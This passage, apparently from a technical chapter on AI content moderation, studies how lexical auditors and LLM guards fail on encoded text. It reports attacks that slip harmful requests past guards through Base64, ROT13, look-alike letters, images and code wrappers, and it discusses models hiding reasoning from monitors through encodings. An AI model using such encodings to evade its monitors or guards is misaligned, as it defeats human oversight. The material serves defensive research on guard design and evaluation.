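Texts in the held-out encoding have to be removed before the program builds its vocabulary and computes idf factors, since both depend on the training texts. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed this rule for types of attack in *MechAudit-40*, removing every record of a held-out type before they normalised features or fitted a detector. Close variants of the encoding have to be removed too. The version of Base64 for web addresses changes only two of the 64 symbols, so training on it would reveal nearly everything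 about the standard version. If ROT13 is the held-out encoding, the training set shouldn't contain an alphabet shift of 13 under another name.

The training data must also not contain any version of a test message. *HaloGuard 1.0* puts a prompt, its harmless counterpart, its translations and all its rewritings in the same split. The search for duplicates has to come before encoding, because "bake the bread" and its Base64 form have no words in common. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that their search for overlap between training and test texts couldn't detect rewritten copies.

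Tuning can leak an encoding even if the training set doesn't contain it. A developer who tries several n-gram lengths and keeps the one that works best on Base64 has used Base64 to design the auditor. Similarly, Oblakov and colleagues changed the training keyboard table to match the test table, so their later result measures performance on a known encoding. They also reserved a set of 156 Russian dialogues and ran the finished guard on it only once. It flagged 56.3% of the safe replies, compared with 4.3% on a set they had used during development. The reserved replies were unusual because they continued role-play from jailbreak attempts, so the tuning may explain only part of the gap.

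The developer should also set the classifier's threshold using only plain text and the encodings used in training. Setting it on examples in the held-out encoding may give higher recall than a real deployment would achieve, because the deployment would have no examples of a new encoding. The developer should report AUROC alongside recall and the false-positive rate.

In any test on encoded text, the harmless messages need the same encoding and wrapper as the harmful ones, and similar lengths. Otherwise an auditor that flags all unfamiliar text would appear to have generalized.

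A lexical auditor is easier to test on unseen encodings than a language model, because its weights come only from the texts its developer chose. A language model has usually been trained on large parts of the web before anyone fine-tunes it as a guard. That training data probably included Base64 and ROT13, so leaving them out of the fine-tuning data doesn't make them new to the model. A randomly generated letter-substitution table would be a fairer test, since that exact table is very unlikely to have been in the training data.

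## Information that is present but that the auditor cannot use

Text encoded in Base64, hexadecimal or ROT13 still contains the whole message, and anyone can decode it. A lexical auditor cannot, because it can only look up n-grams and add their weights, which is not enough to undo even a simple encoding. A classifier that does well on the original text may therefore do worse on the encoded version, even though both contain the same information.

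### What a reversible encoding preserves

Mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's information theory, describes how much a text X reveals about its label Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading the text, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty after reading it, both in bits. If half the texts in a collection are about baking, H(Y) is 1 bit. If a reader can always tell from the text whether it is about baking, H(Y | X) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

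A reversible encoding leaves this figure unchanged. In ROT13, "onxr oernq" stands for "bake bread" and nothing else, so both strings give the same probability that the message is about baking. The same is true of every other text, so the average stays the same. *Beyond Homophily* (2026), a paper on attacks that reconstruct graph data, states the general rule that I(f(X); Y) = I(X; Y) if f is reversible. Leetspeak and lowercased Base64 are not fully reversible, so they can lose a little information.

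A related theorem, the data processing inequality, implies that processing a text cannot increase its mutual information with the label. Decoding a Base64 string therefore adds no information in Shannon's sense. Yet an auditor that fails on the encoded string can succeed once a program has decoded it, so the failure must have a cause other than missing information.

The auditor itself loses information when it converts a text into n-gram counts, and how much it loses depends on how the text is written. In Base64, for example, "bake the bread" and "sweep the floor" give the baking auditor the same row of zeros, so no choice of weights can separate them.

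### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is trying to predict the label. It starts with a set of allowed predictors, called V, such as all logistic regressions on 20,000 n-gram features. Each predictor assigns a probability to every label, and its loss on a text is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of 50% costs 1 bit, 90% costs 0.15 bits and 10% costs 3.3 bits. The usable information is

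I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with the text. If half the texts are about baking, the best loss without the text is 1 bit. If the best predictor in V gives the correct label a probability of 90% on every plain text, the usable information is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits. If no predictor in V can do better than 50% on the encoded texts, it is zero.

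V must include predictors that ignore the text, so usable information can't be negative. If V includes every possible function, as it would for a reader with unlimited computing power, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

Xu and colleagues use RSA encryption to illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information. A plaintext and its encrypted form have the same mutual information with any label, but ordinary language-processing programs can use almost none of the information in the encrypted form until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore raise usable information, although it can't raise mutual information. Decoding Base64 likewise raises the information that a lexical auditor can use.

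*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) found that 50 potentially offensive words in one hate-speech dataset contained most of the label information that BERT, a neural language model, could use. If an encoding replaced those words with strings BERT couldn't read, most of that information would become unusable to the model, even though a person with a decoder could recover every word.

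RSA is a much harder case than Base64. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives a formal example using one-way permutations, functions that are easy to compute but assumed infeasible to reverse. A string and its scrambled version both carry n bits of information about the original string. Anyone with the original can quickly compute whether a chosen set of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but no efficient program given only the scrambled version can answer a randomly chosen question of this kind noticeably better than by guessing.

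Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that data can look random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power. Decoding Base64 takes very little computing power and only a few lines of code. A lexical auditor fails because it doesn't run those lines. A developer can add the same decoder before the auditor or inside it, and the usable information will be the same either way.

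### A class of auditors and one fitted auditor

Usable information describes the best predictor in V for a particular kind of text. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that estimating it assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution. Training an auditor on plain text and testing it on ROT13 breaks this assumption. The auditor's failure doesn't show that lexical auditors in general can't use ROT13 text, since retraining on text encoded with a known letter table can give the encoded n-grams the same weights as their plain-text counterparts.

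A ROT13 text contains as much usable information as the plaintext for lexical auditors as a class, because an auditor could be trained on ROT13. An auditor already trained on plaintext can use almost none of that information. With Base64, auditors limited to whole-word features could use little of the information even if they were trained on encoded text.

An auditor used on the wrong kind of text can do worse than one that ignores the text. The baking auditor gives "Bake the bread, then slice the bread" a probability of 0.75 of being about baking, for a loss of 0.42 bits, which is 0.58 bits better than a 50% guess. In Base64, the same sentence scores −1.5, or a probability of 0.18, for a loss of 2.45 bits, which is 1.45 bits worse than guessing.

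Suppose every text in the collection is in Base64, half are about baking, and every text scores −1.5. The auditor's average loss is then 1.37 bits. Changing the intercept to 0 would make every prediction 50% and reduce the loss to 1 bit, the lowest that any constant prediction can achieve here. Resetting the intercept therefore removes only the extra loss caused by a badly chosen default.

Decoding avoids both problems. If it recovers the plaintext exactly, the auditor gets the kind of text it was built for and needs no retraining.

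### Comparing the recipient with the auditor

An encoded message is a problem for oversight when its recipient can use it and the auditor can't. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) give a way to measure this difference in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, but the method also works for messages that are openly encoded.

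They replace log loss with any measure of success at a task, such as accuracy. The information a reader can use is then the improvement in its best achievable accuracy when it receives the message. The gap is

Δ = I(recipient) − I(auditor)

Dividing Δ by I(recipient) gives the normalised gap, the share of the recipient's benefit that the auditor doesn't get. If a message raises the recipient's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the auditor's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.75.

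The gap is also zero if neither reader can use the message. There would therefore have been little or no gap between a lexical auditor and the small models that failed on Base64 in Maddula's tests, but there would be one between the auditor and a stronger model.

Anwar and colleagues used ROT13 to show that the gap depends on what the auditor is looking for. They had the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write out its reasoning on school maths problems from GSM8k and on maths, physics, chemistry and business questions from MMLU-Pro. At the start of a random half of the answers, they inserted a remark that the writer was being tested.

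The same model then served as both recipient and auditor. As the recipient it read the plain reasoning, which simulated perfect decoding, and as the auditor it read the ROT13 version. The two tasks were to detect the planted remark and to answer the original question. In a separate experiment, the researchers had the numbers spelled out as words before applying ROT13.

| Auditor's task | Accuracy without the reasoning | With plain reasoning | With ROT13 reasoning | Normalised gap |
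|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k: detect the remark | 50% | 95.0% | 50.4% | 0.99 |
| GSM8k: give the answer | 32% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 0.01 |
| GSM8k: give the answer, numbers spelled out | 32% | 91.7% | 27.6% | 1.00 |
| MMLU-Pro: detect the remark | 50% | 87.2% | 49.2% | 1.00 |
| MMLU-Pro: give the answer | 44% | 69.8% | 67.6% | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro: give the answer, numbers spelled out | 44% | 70.2% | 41.8% | 1.00 |

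When every word was in ROT13, the auditor could only guess whether the remark was there. It could still answer most of the questions, because ROT13 doesn't change digits. For example, "4 loaves need 12 cups" becomes "4 ybnirf arrq 12 phcf". When the numbers were spelled out, ROT13 hid them too, and the auditor did worse with the reasoning than without it. The researchers counted the usable information in the reasoning as zero, since a reader can always ignore a message.

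The same would happen with a lexical auditor. "Bake at 350" is "onxr ng 350" in ROT13, so an auditor could still apply any weight it had for "350" but not the one for "bake". An auditor that looks for card numbers might work normally on ROT13 text while one that looks for threats failed completely. A developer who measures the gap on only one of these tasks could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other. Base64 and hexadecimal would not produce this difference because they encode the digits as well.

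The size of the gap also depends on how much the auditor reasons before answering. The 14-billion-parameter model had to answer immediately. In another experiment, a model solving coin-flip puzzles wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. When the researchers made the auditor reason for longer, it worked out the code more often and the gap shrank.

A large gap doesn't always mean that the auditor can't read the message. In a test with a cipher that replaces pairs of letters, the normalised gap reached 1.00 with GPT-5 as the auditor but only 0.20 with the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when given the cipher, possibly because of its safety training. Anwar and colleagues also prove that a weaker auditor can produce a gap even when the sender has hidden nothing. A comparison on the plaintext is therefore needed to show how much of the gap comes from the encoding.

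### When the message never reaches the auditor

An auditor can also fail because it never receives the message. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this with three guards in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They sent each guard 100 harmful requests as ordinary text, then sent the same words as images, without encoding them. The text field accompanying each image contained the same sentence, "Answer the question shown in the image."

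| Guard | Can read images? | Blocked as text | Blocked as image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | No | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | Yes | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The two text-only guards also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as images, half of them chosen to be easily mistaken for harmful ones. They gave the same verdict on all 300 images. The baking auditor also gives a constant verdict on Base64, but Base64 strings differ from message to message and still contain everything in the plaintext. The guards received the same placeholder sentence for every image, and that sentence has no mutual information with the label. By the data processing inequality, no processing of it could help tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Character n-grams, retraining, a Base64 decoder and a larger language model would all fail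 if they received only the placeholder.

When Zhang, Guan and colleagues hid harmful requests inside a Python program that the model had to complete, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100. It blocked 98 when they gave it the same requests in plain text. The information was in the encoded prompts, but the guard couldn't use most of it. A deployed guard would see the plain requests only if something decoded the prompts first. The researchers didn't test harmless requests in the same form, so the comparison doesn't show how well WildGuard could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

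When a guard cannot read images, the amount of harmful output depends on the model it protects. With no guard, Pixtral-12B, a model that reads images, gave harmful answers to 60% of the image requests. The rate was 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that could read images. Another model, InternVL3-8B, refused most image requests by itself. With a text-only guard in front of it, 91 of 100 responses were refusals. All 91 came from the model, but a developer who counted only refusals could have credited them to the guard.

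A developer can log the auditor's exact input to check whether it receives the message. If the log contains a different string for each message, decoding or a stronger classifier may help. If every image request appears as the same placeholder, the developer has to give the auditor the image or the text extracted from it.

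## Decoding text before classifying it

If encoded messages do reach the auditor, the most direct remedy is to decode them before classifying them, which needs no retraining. But the encoded parts of a text and their encodings aren't known in advance, and a wrong guess about either can destroy evidence or create false evidence.

Decoding text before classifying it predates today's chatbots. In *Shielding Google's Language Toxicity Model Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Nestor Rodriguez and Sergio Rojas-Galeano put a deobfuscation filter in front of Google's toxicity classifier. On about 24,000 distorted comments, the filter made it possible to restore the toxicity scores but roughly doubled the processing time.

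### The pipeline

A decoding pipeline keeps the raw text and adds a new version after each round of cleaning and decoding that changes it. The auditor then scores every version, including the raw text.

```
function make_views(text, max_rounds):
    views = [text]                       # always keep the raw text
    current = text
    repeat max_rounds times:
        next = current
        for each span in find_spans(current):
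            clean = NFKC(span)
            clean = remove_invisible(clean)
            clean = map_lookalikes(clean)
            replace span in next with decode(clean)
        if next == current: stop         # nothing changed
        add next to views
        current = next
    return views

function decode(span):
    for each d in [binary, hexadecimal, base64]:
        if span fits d's format and d(span) is printable text:
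            return d(span)
    for each d in [rot13, reverse, leetspeak]:
        if d(span) has more dictionary words than span:
            return d(span)
    return span                          # no decoder worked

function is_flagged(text):
    return max(score(v) for v in make_views(text, 3)) > threshold
```

The function find_spans marks parts of a text that look unusual, such as words that mix two alphabets or contain invisible characters, long runs of characters without a space, and neighboring words that aren't in a dictionary. It can also use character statistics that reveal an encoding.

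NFKC is a standard way of replacing variant forms of a character with the ordinary one. For example, Unicode, which gives every character a number, has separate numbers for "A" and the wide "Ａ" used in East Asian typesetting, and NFKC replaces the wide "Ａ" with "A".

The harmless message in the table shows all the steps. "Decode" is in wide letters, the "і" in "thіs" is Cyrillic, and the dot marks an invisible zero-width space. The last part is "bake bread" encoded in ROT13 and then in Base64.

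| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Raw text (view 1) | Ｄｅｃｏｄｅ thіs: b254ci·BvZXJucQ== |
| NFKC | Decode thіs: b254ci·BvZXJucQ== |
| Remove invisible characters | Decode thіs: b254ciBvZXJucQ== |
| Map look-alike letters | Decode this: b254ciBvZXJucQ== |
| Base64 decoder (view 2) | Decode this: onxr oernq |
| Second round: ROT13 decoder (view 3) | Decode this: bake bread |
| Third round | No change, so the loop stops |

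The five-feature baking auditor scores the first two views at −1.5, its default, and the third at about 1.15. The highest score is above the threshold of 0, so the auditor flags the message. If the program averaged the three scores instead, it would get about −0.6 and the message would pass, because the two unreadable views would outweigh the readable one.

The pipeline decodes leetspeak near the end, not during cleaning, because swapping digits for letters would turn "b254" into "b2sa" and ruin a Base64 string. Converting the text to lower case also has to wait until decoding is finished. The pipeline tries binary before hexadecimal and hexadecimal before Base64 because a string of 0s and 1s fits all three formats, and the narrowest format that fits is the most likely.

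The readability check for Base64 requires only printable output. Few strings decode from Base64 to printable text by accident, so printable output is good evidence that the decoder was the right one. Requiring English words at that stage would have rejected "onxr oernq" and stopped the example one step too early. ROT13 and reversal accept any input and always produce printable output, so their check has to look for dictionary words. This check misses text that is both reversed and in ROT13, because undoing either one alone produces no dictionary words. The developer has to add the pair as a single decoder.

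### Where the steps fail

NFKC converts wide letters, mathematical bold letters and similar variants to plain letters, but it does not change Cyrillic "а" because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from Latin "a". NFKC can also damage ordinary text. For example, it turns "1½ cups" into "11⁄2 cups", which is one reason to keep the raw view.

Removing every invisible character before classification can damage text, because some of them are needed. Persian spelling uses one to separate parts of a word, and many emojis consist of several symbols joined by another. If a writer has replaced every space with a zero-width space, removing them produces "bakethebread", in which a word-based classifier can't recognize "bake", "the" or "bread".

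A table that replaces look-alike characters with the Latin letters they resemble fixes Cyrillic letters in English words, but it would also turn the Russian word "сор" ("litter") into "cop". Developers can reduce such errors by applying the table only to words that mix alphabets, but this misses words made up entirely of look-alikes. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) collected 2,433 disguised spellings from real offensive tweets, and 172 of them (7%) contained no ordinary letters. A fixed table also goes out of date. In the same dataset, previously unseen look-alikes appeared every year from 2009 to 2022.

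Leetspeak can be ambiguous to decode because one character can stand for several letters. A dictionary resolves many cases, such as "F111ing", which has eight possible readings but only one that is a word, "filling". It can't resolve "ma1l", where the 1 could be an i or an l, because "mail" and "mall" are both words and only the rest of the sentence can show which is meant.

Short Base64 strings and ordinary words can look alike. The word "dish" is valid Base64 and decodes to "v+!". A random string of four Base64 symbols has about a 5% chance of decoding to printable English characters, compared with about 0.3% for eight symbols and about 1 in 150,000 for sixteen. A minimum length of 16 symbols therefore prevents nearly all such accidents, but the pipeline would then skip "YmFrZQ==", which decodes to "bake".

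The limit on rounds leaves longer chains of encodings partly decoded. Raising the limit adds little computation in this version, which keeps only one result per span. A more thorough version would keep the output of all six decoders in every round, but could then have 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 views of a single span after three rounds.

If the program has no decoder for an encoding, the message stays encoded, but the program can record that it found a suspicious span and failed to decode it. The developer can then send the text to a slower check, so that it doesn't pass just because it got the default score.

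### The cost of more views

Each view gives the auditor another chance to flag a harmless text. If the false-positive rate is 1% per view and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k views is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

If each view has a 1% false positive rate, the total rate for eight views is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. Among 10,000 harmless texts, the auditor would flag about 770 instead of 100. To bring the total back to 1%, the developer would have to raise the threshold until the rate per view fell to about 0.13%, and the auditor would then miss more harmful texts.

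Views of the same text share many words, so their errors overlap and the real figure is usually lower. If the same 1% of texts caused false alarms in every view, the total would stay at 1%. Most texts also produce no extra views. The coding assistant in the earlier example receives 10,000 prompts a day, and about 200 of them contain harmless encoded text. If only those 200 produced eight views, independent errors would raise false alarms from about 100 to about 114. The extra false alarms would fall on people with a reason to send encoded text, whose encoded prompts would be wrongly flagged nearly eight times as often as other prompts.

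A developer can set the threshold without assuming independence by running the whole pipeline on harmless traffic, including harmless encoded text, and taking the highest score for each text. The threshold is then the value that 1% of those scores exceed.

### Look-alike letters and misspellings

Cooper and colleagues tested how much normalisation helps on 700 real tweets, many of which contained Cyrillic look-alikes. They ran four neural hate-speech detectors on the original tweets, on versions corrected by hand and on versions corrected by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In one GPT-4o-mini method, a program replaced every non-Latin character with a blank and the model filled in the blanks. In the other, the model received the original characters and selected which to replace.

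| Version of the tweets | F1, detector 1 | F1, detector 2 | F1, detector 3 | F1, detector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Model fills in blanks | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Model replaces look-alikes | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Corrected by hand | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Directly replacing look-alike characters improved detection almost as much as correcting the tweets by hand. The detectors made nearly as many errors on the hand-corrected tweets, so most of the remaining errors were not caused by look-alikes.

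None of the four existing tools in the comparison raised any detector's score above 0.52. One of them, NFKD, applies the same replacements as NFKC but leaves accents as separate characters. Its output was no closer to the hand-corrected tweets than the untreated tweets were (average similarity 0.53 for both).

Normalisation also worked better than retraining. F1 was between 0.70 and 0.88 when Cooper and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on unchanged tweets, and 0.92 or 0.93 when they used the model's corrected versions for both.

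A lexical auditor is attractive, though, because it takes little compute and isn't affected by instructions in the text. Sending every suspicious text through a language model first gives up both advantages. A developer could use the model only for words that a table of look-alike characters can't resolve.

Spelling can be corrected without a language model. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) extended the usual email cleaning with a spelling corrector and a program that splits run-together words. They then used DeepWordBug, which makes small changes such as "acc0unt l0cked", to alter phishing emails until a classifier accepted them as legitimate. The table shows how many of these emails the same classifier caught after preprocessing. It caught none of them before preprocessing, because the researchers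 kept only emails that had fooled it.

| Classifier | Caught after basic cleaning | Caught after cleaning, correction and splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15.8% | 94.2% |
| Nearest neighbors | 16.9% | 46.7% |
| Random forest | 15.5% | 87.3% |
| Neural network | 18.2% | 88.8% |
| Support vector machine | 85.1% | 77.5% |

Correction appears to help four of the five classifiers a great deal, but each row compares two classifiers that Kulal and colleagues trained and attacked separately, so the emails differ too. That may be why the support vector machine seems to get worse. DeepWordBug also looked only for changes that would fool the classifier without the corrector. An attacker who could also test emails against the corrector might find changes that survive it.

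The classifiers in this test used Word2Vec instead of n-gram counts. Word2Vec represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which it appears. Kulal and colleagues tested TF-IDF features only on ordinary mail, where the extra preprocessing raised the accuracy of all five TF-IDF classifiers. The random forest improved most, from 93.3% to 94.8%. Of the ten classifiers that used Word2Vec or a similar method, six became slightly less accurate. Correcting spelling can therefore raise or lower accuracy on ordinary text, depending on the features.

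The pipeline would also need changes to handle Base64, because its basic cleaning deletes digits and special characters, which would corrupt the string before decoding.

### Checking a guess against its context

Chinese writers often disguise a word by replacing it with another that sounds the same. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, built a program that reverses this in two steps. It first finds every string that sounds like an entry in a list of toxic words, allowing for regional accents. It then replaces a string with the matching toxic word only if a language model gives the sentence a higher probability with the replacement than without it.

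On ToxiCloakCN, a collection of disguised toxic sentences, replacing every match gave an F1 of 2.8 out of 100 for correcting whole sentences. Adding the second step, the context check, raised it to 70.0. This measure counts a sentence as a failure if the program misses a disguised character or changes one that wasn't disguised. Without the check, the program would turn the Chinese word for "clean" into a word for "troll", because the two sound alike. On a second dataset, replacing every match gave 64.0, and the check raised it to 88.5.

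These figures measure recovery of the original words, not detection of harm, but they matter for the pipeline because a decoder that accepts every possible match would pass the auditor harmful words that nobody wrote. The dictionary test in the pseudocode is a weaker check than a language model. It would accept "mall" in "I'll ma1l the recipe", while a model that read the whole sentence would rank "mail" higher.

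Recovering the original text gets much harder when a writer combines several obfuscation rules. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) made two to four kinds of change to each Korean sentence, including altered sounds, look-alike symbols, foreign scripts and reordered syllables. They scored attempts to restore the originals using chrF, which measures overlap in character n-grams on a scale from 0 to 100.

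| Who restored the text | chrF |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), no examples | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on the task | 36.3 |
| GPT-4.1, five examples | 52.6 |
| Native Korean speakers | 82.1 |

People could still read the sentences, so the rewriting had not destroyed the message. An auditor given GPT-4.1's output would still see a text that differed considerably from the original. This would directly hurt character features, which depend on the same kind of overlap that chrF measures. Newer models may do better.

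Lee and colleagues did not classify the restored text, but trained classifiers on the disguised text itself. XLM-R, a multilingual neural network, had an F1 of 53.7 on disguised sentences after training on plain ones, and 89.6 after training on disguised ones. Training on disguised sentences also raised its F1 on plain sentences slightly, from 95.1 to 96.3. So when the disguising rules are known but hard to reverse, training on examples can work better than decoding.

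### A Base64 recogniser in use

*Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a detector that checks for Base64 before passing the input to a recursive language model, a setup in which one model writes and runs code that breaks up the input and passes the pieces to other models. A fixed program tests whether the input is long enough, whether enough of its characters belong to the Base64 alphabet, and whether it decodes. If the input passes all three tests, the detector works on the decoded text from then on. The alphabet test alone does little to distinguish Base64 from ordinary English, because every English letter is also a Base64 symbol.

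If the detector has decoded a text and the models classify it as safe, a further rule changes the verdict to malicious when the decoded bytes contain typical jailbreak words or the decoded text is hard to read. The second condition catches chained encodings that the detector can't undo because it supports only Base64. But a photograph or a security key in Base64 also decodes to unreadable characters, so a rule like this can flag harmless data as malicious.

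The detector caught 92.5%, 97.0% and 98.0% of 400 attacks with three different screening models. It flagged 0%, 0.5% and 2.0% of 200 harmless prompts written by a language model. GPT-5.2 caught 59.6% of the attacks alone and 98.0% as part of the detector. The baseline figures contain an error, since they include both 100% precision and a 1.67% false-positive rate, and a detector with any false alarms can't have perfect precision.

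These results don't show whether the Base64 step helps. The attacks came from AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak prompts to read like natural text, and Shavit did not test the detector without that step. The whole improvement may come from splitting the input and checking each piece. The detector also took up to three times as long as the model alone.

### When decoding makes detection worse

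Zhang, Wang and colleagues switched off the decoding step in *Blind, Not Weak* (July 2026). They rewrote 100 harmful requests in eleven ways. Five were in text, including mathematical notation, Base64 and program code, and six were images of text. A model with 7 billion parameters transcribed any image, then restated the request in plain English, and a guard judged the restatement. If the guard let the request through, the same model answered the original version.

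The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of the eleven versions got a harmful answer, so lower is better. "Not decoded" means the guard received the text or the transcription without the restatement. The last two columns show how often the system refused harmless prompts.

| Guard | Harmful: decoded | Harmful: not decoded | Harmful: guard checks both | Harmless refused: decoded | Harmless refused: guard checks both |
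|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 68% | 66% | 43% | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 64% | 50% | 62% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 58% | 49% | 33% | 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 81% | 68% | 58% | 47% | 62% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 71% | 82% | 63% | 59% | 85% |

Removing the decoding step barely changed the results for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, improved results for Llama Guard 3 and ThinkGuard, and worsened them for GuardReasoner-VL. The results without decoding came from a separate run for every model except WildGuard, and repeated runs differed by up to 8 to 10 points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore consider only the 20-point improvement for Llama Guard 3 unambiguous.

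Llama Guard 3 did worse with decoding because it already handled one of the encodings well. It blocked 94% of the requests hidden in program code when it received the code itself, but only 21% after the model had restated them. In one example, the restatement described a harmless programming task and referred to the hidden request only as "a main task". WildGuard blocked only 28% of these requests before decoding and 27% after.

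Restating a request also discards words. For the six kinds of image, the transcriptions kept 80% of the important words in the original requests, while the restatements kept only 40%. WildGuard blocked 92% of the attacks when given the raw transcription and about 69% when given the restatement. A lexical auditor would probably suffer more because it relies only on words. Results also depend on how the model's instructions are worded. On nine of the eleven rewritings, two rewordings of the instructions reduced the share of harmful answers with WildGuard from 45% to 28% and 39%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 64% to 79% and 76%.

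These losses come from paraphrasing, which an exact decoder doesn't do. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests, neither of two small models correctly restated any of 100 Base64 requests. When the researchers ran an ordinary Base64 decoder on 120 encoded requests to check their data, it recovered all of them, character for character. For encodings with a published rule, a few lines of code take less computation and are more reliable than a small language model.

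Even a decoder that makes no mistakes can remove useful evidence if the auditor has learned to recognize encoded spellings. For the word-based auditor in *PIDS-Bench*, mapping "d1sr3g4rd" back to "disregard" could replace a spelling typical of attacks with a word that harmless questions also use.

Keeping the raw view, as the pseudocode does, prevents that loss. In the table, harmful answers were least common for all five guards when the guard checked the text both before and after decoding. Refusals of harmless prompts also rose, by 21 points for WildGuard but by only 2 for Llama Guard 3. The harmless prompts were chosen because they sound dangerous, and the model refused 26% of them with no guard, so these rates would be lower on ordinary traffic.

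Decoding also can't make an auditor better than it is on plaintext. If a pipeline recovers 90% of encoded harmful messages, and the auditor catches 80% of harmful messages in plaintext, the auditor will catch about 72% of the encoded ones. Majhi and colleagues' linear classifiers caught only about a quarter of unfamiliar jailbreaks written in ordinary words. With the same pipeline, they would catch about 23% of those jailbreaks in encoded form, and a better decoder could add only two or three percentage points.

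## Classifiers and probes built on language models

A developer can avoid writing a decoder for every encoding by using a classifier that reads encoded text itself. Language models are the obvious basis for one, since the larger ones can decode Base64 and ROT13 without tools. But a classifier built on a language model judges an encoded message by its content only if it meets three conditions:

1. The model works out what the message says.
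2. The layer or output that the classifier reads carries what the model worked out.
3. The verdict acts on it.

A separate decoder in front of a guard meets the first condition for it. Without one, the developer sees only that a harmful text passed, and can't tell which of the three points failed. The losses multiply, as in a decoding pipeline. If each step succeeds on 90% of the messages that reach it, the classifier catches 73%.

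### What tokens and embeddings provide

After the tokenizer splits a text, a language model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Tokens with similar uses have similar embeddings, so "bread" and "loaf" end up close together. Unlike an n-gram classifier, a classifier that uses embeddings can therefore recognize a recipe that mentions only loaves, even if its own training examples mentioned only bread.

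The advantage disappears when someone encodes the word. A tokenizer might split "oernq" into "o", "ern" and "q". The embedding of "ern" reflects its use in words like "modern" and "stern", and nothing in the table links the three pieces to bread.

The simplest embedding classifier averages the embeddings e₁ to e_T of a text's T tokens and applies a list of weights w:

s = b + w · (1/T) Σ eₜ = b + (1/T) Σ (w · eₜ)

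The product w · eₜ is one fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. This classifier is therefore a lexical auditor whose features are tokens. Like other lexical auditors, it would need training on an encoding to learn useful weights for the encoded pieces. Most tokenizers can fall back on single bytes, so every piece of an unfamiliar word has a value, but that value doesn't help if it reflects unrelated words.

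Most tokenizers preserve capital letters and order, so a Base64 string can be recovered from its tokens, but not from a list of lowercase n-gram counts. The model has to decode the string in its layers, each of which updates the numbers representing each token using the tokens around it. Whether it can do this depends on what it learned in training. Even if the model decodes the string, a classifier that reads too early a layer will miss the decoded content, and a guard trained only on plain English may have learned to classify text without using that content.

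### When a model learns a cipher

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested the first condition by comparing a model before and after it learned to read a cipher. They read the model's internal activity with probes. At each token t, a probe computes

zₜ = b + w · ψₜ

where ψₜ is a list of the model's internal values at that token, taken from all its layers. The formula is the same as the lexical auditor's, with internal values in place of n-gram counts.

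Like the lexical auditor, probes can give too much weight to alarming words. To reduce this, He and colleagues average the scores over windows of 16 tokens and train on the mean of the eight highest windows, so that no single window determines the result. They also penalize uneven scores on harmless texts during training.

The researchers trained this probe and three others on plain text from Llama-3.1-8B to detect conversations about biological weapons. They then encoded the users' messages with five ciphers that replace or reorder single characters. These ciphers are rare in models' training text, and the original model couldn't read them. For each cipher, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on encoded chat conversations until it could read that cipher. They left the probes unchanged.

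| Input | AUROC, main probe | AUROC, all four probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.999 | – |
| Five ciphers, original model | 0.61–0.64 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Five ciphers, after the model learned them | 0.97–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |

The probes' weights were the same in both cipher rows, so the recovery must have come from the model. Once the model could read a cipher, it represented encoded messages enough like plain ones for a probe trained on plain text to recognize them. A lexical auditor in front of the same model would not have improved, because fine-tuning the model doesn't change the characters the auditor counts.

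The experiment supports the first two conditions together. Before fine-tuning, no layer contained the message, and afterwards the layers contained it in a form that a weighted sum could use. The original model's scores near 0.6 are not evidence that it partly understood the ciphers, because He and colleagues treat them as close to chance and didn't control for length, which alone can produce a score of that size.

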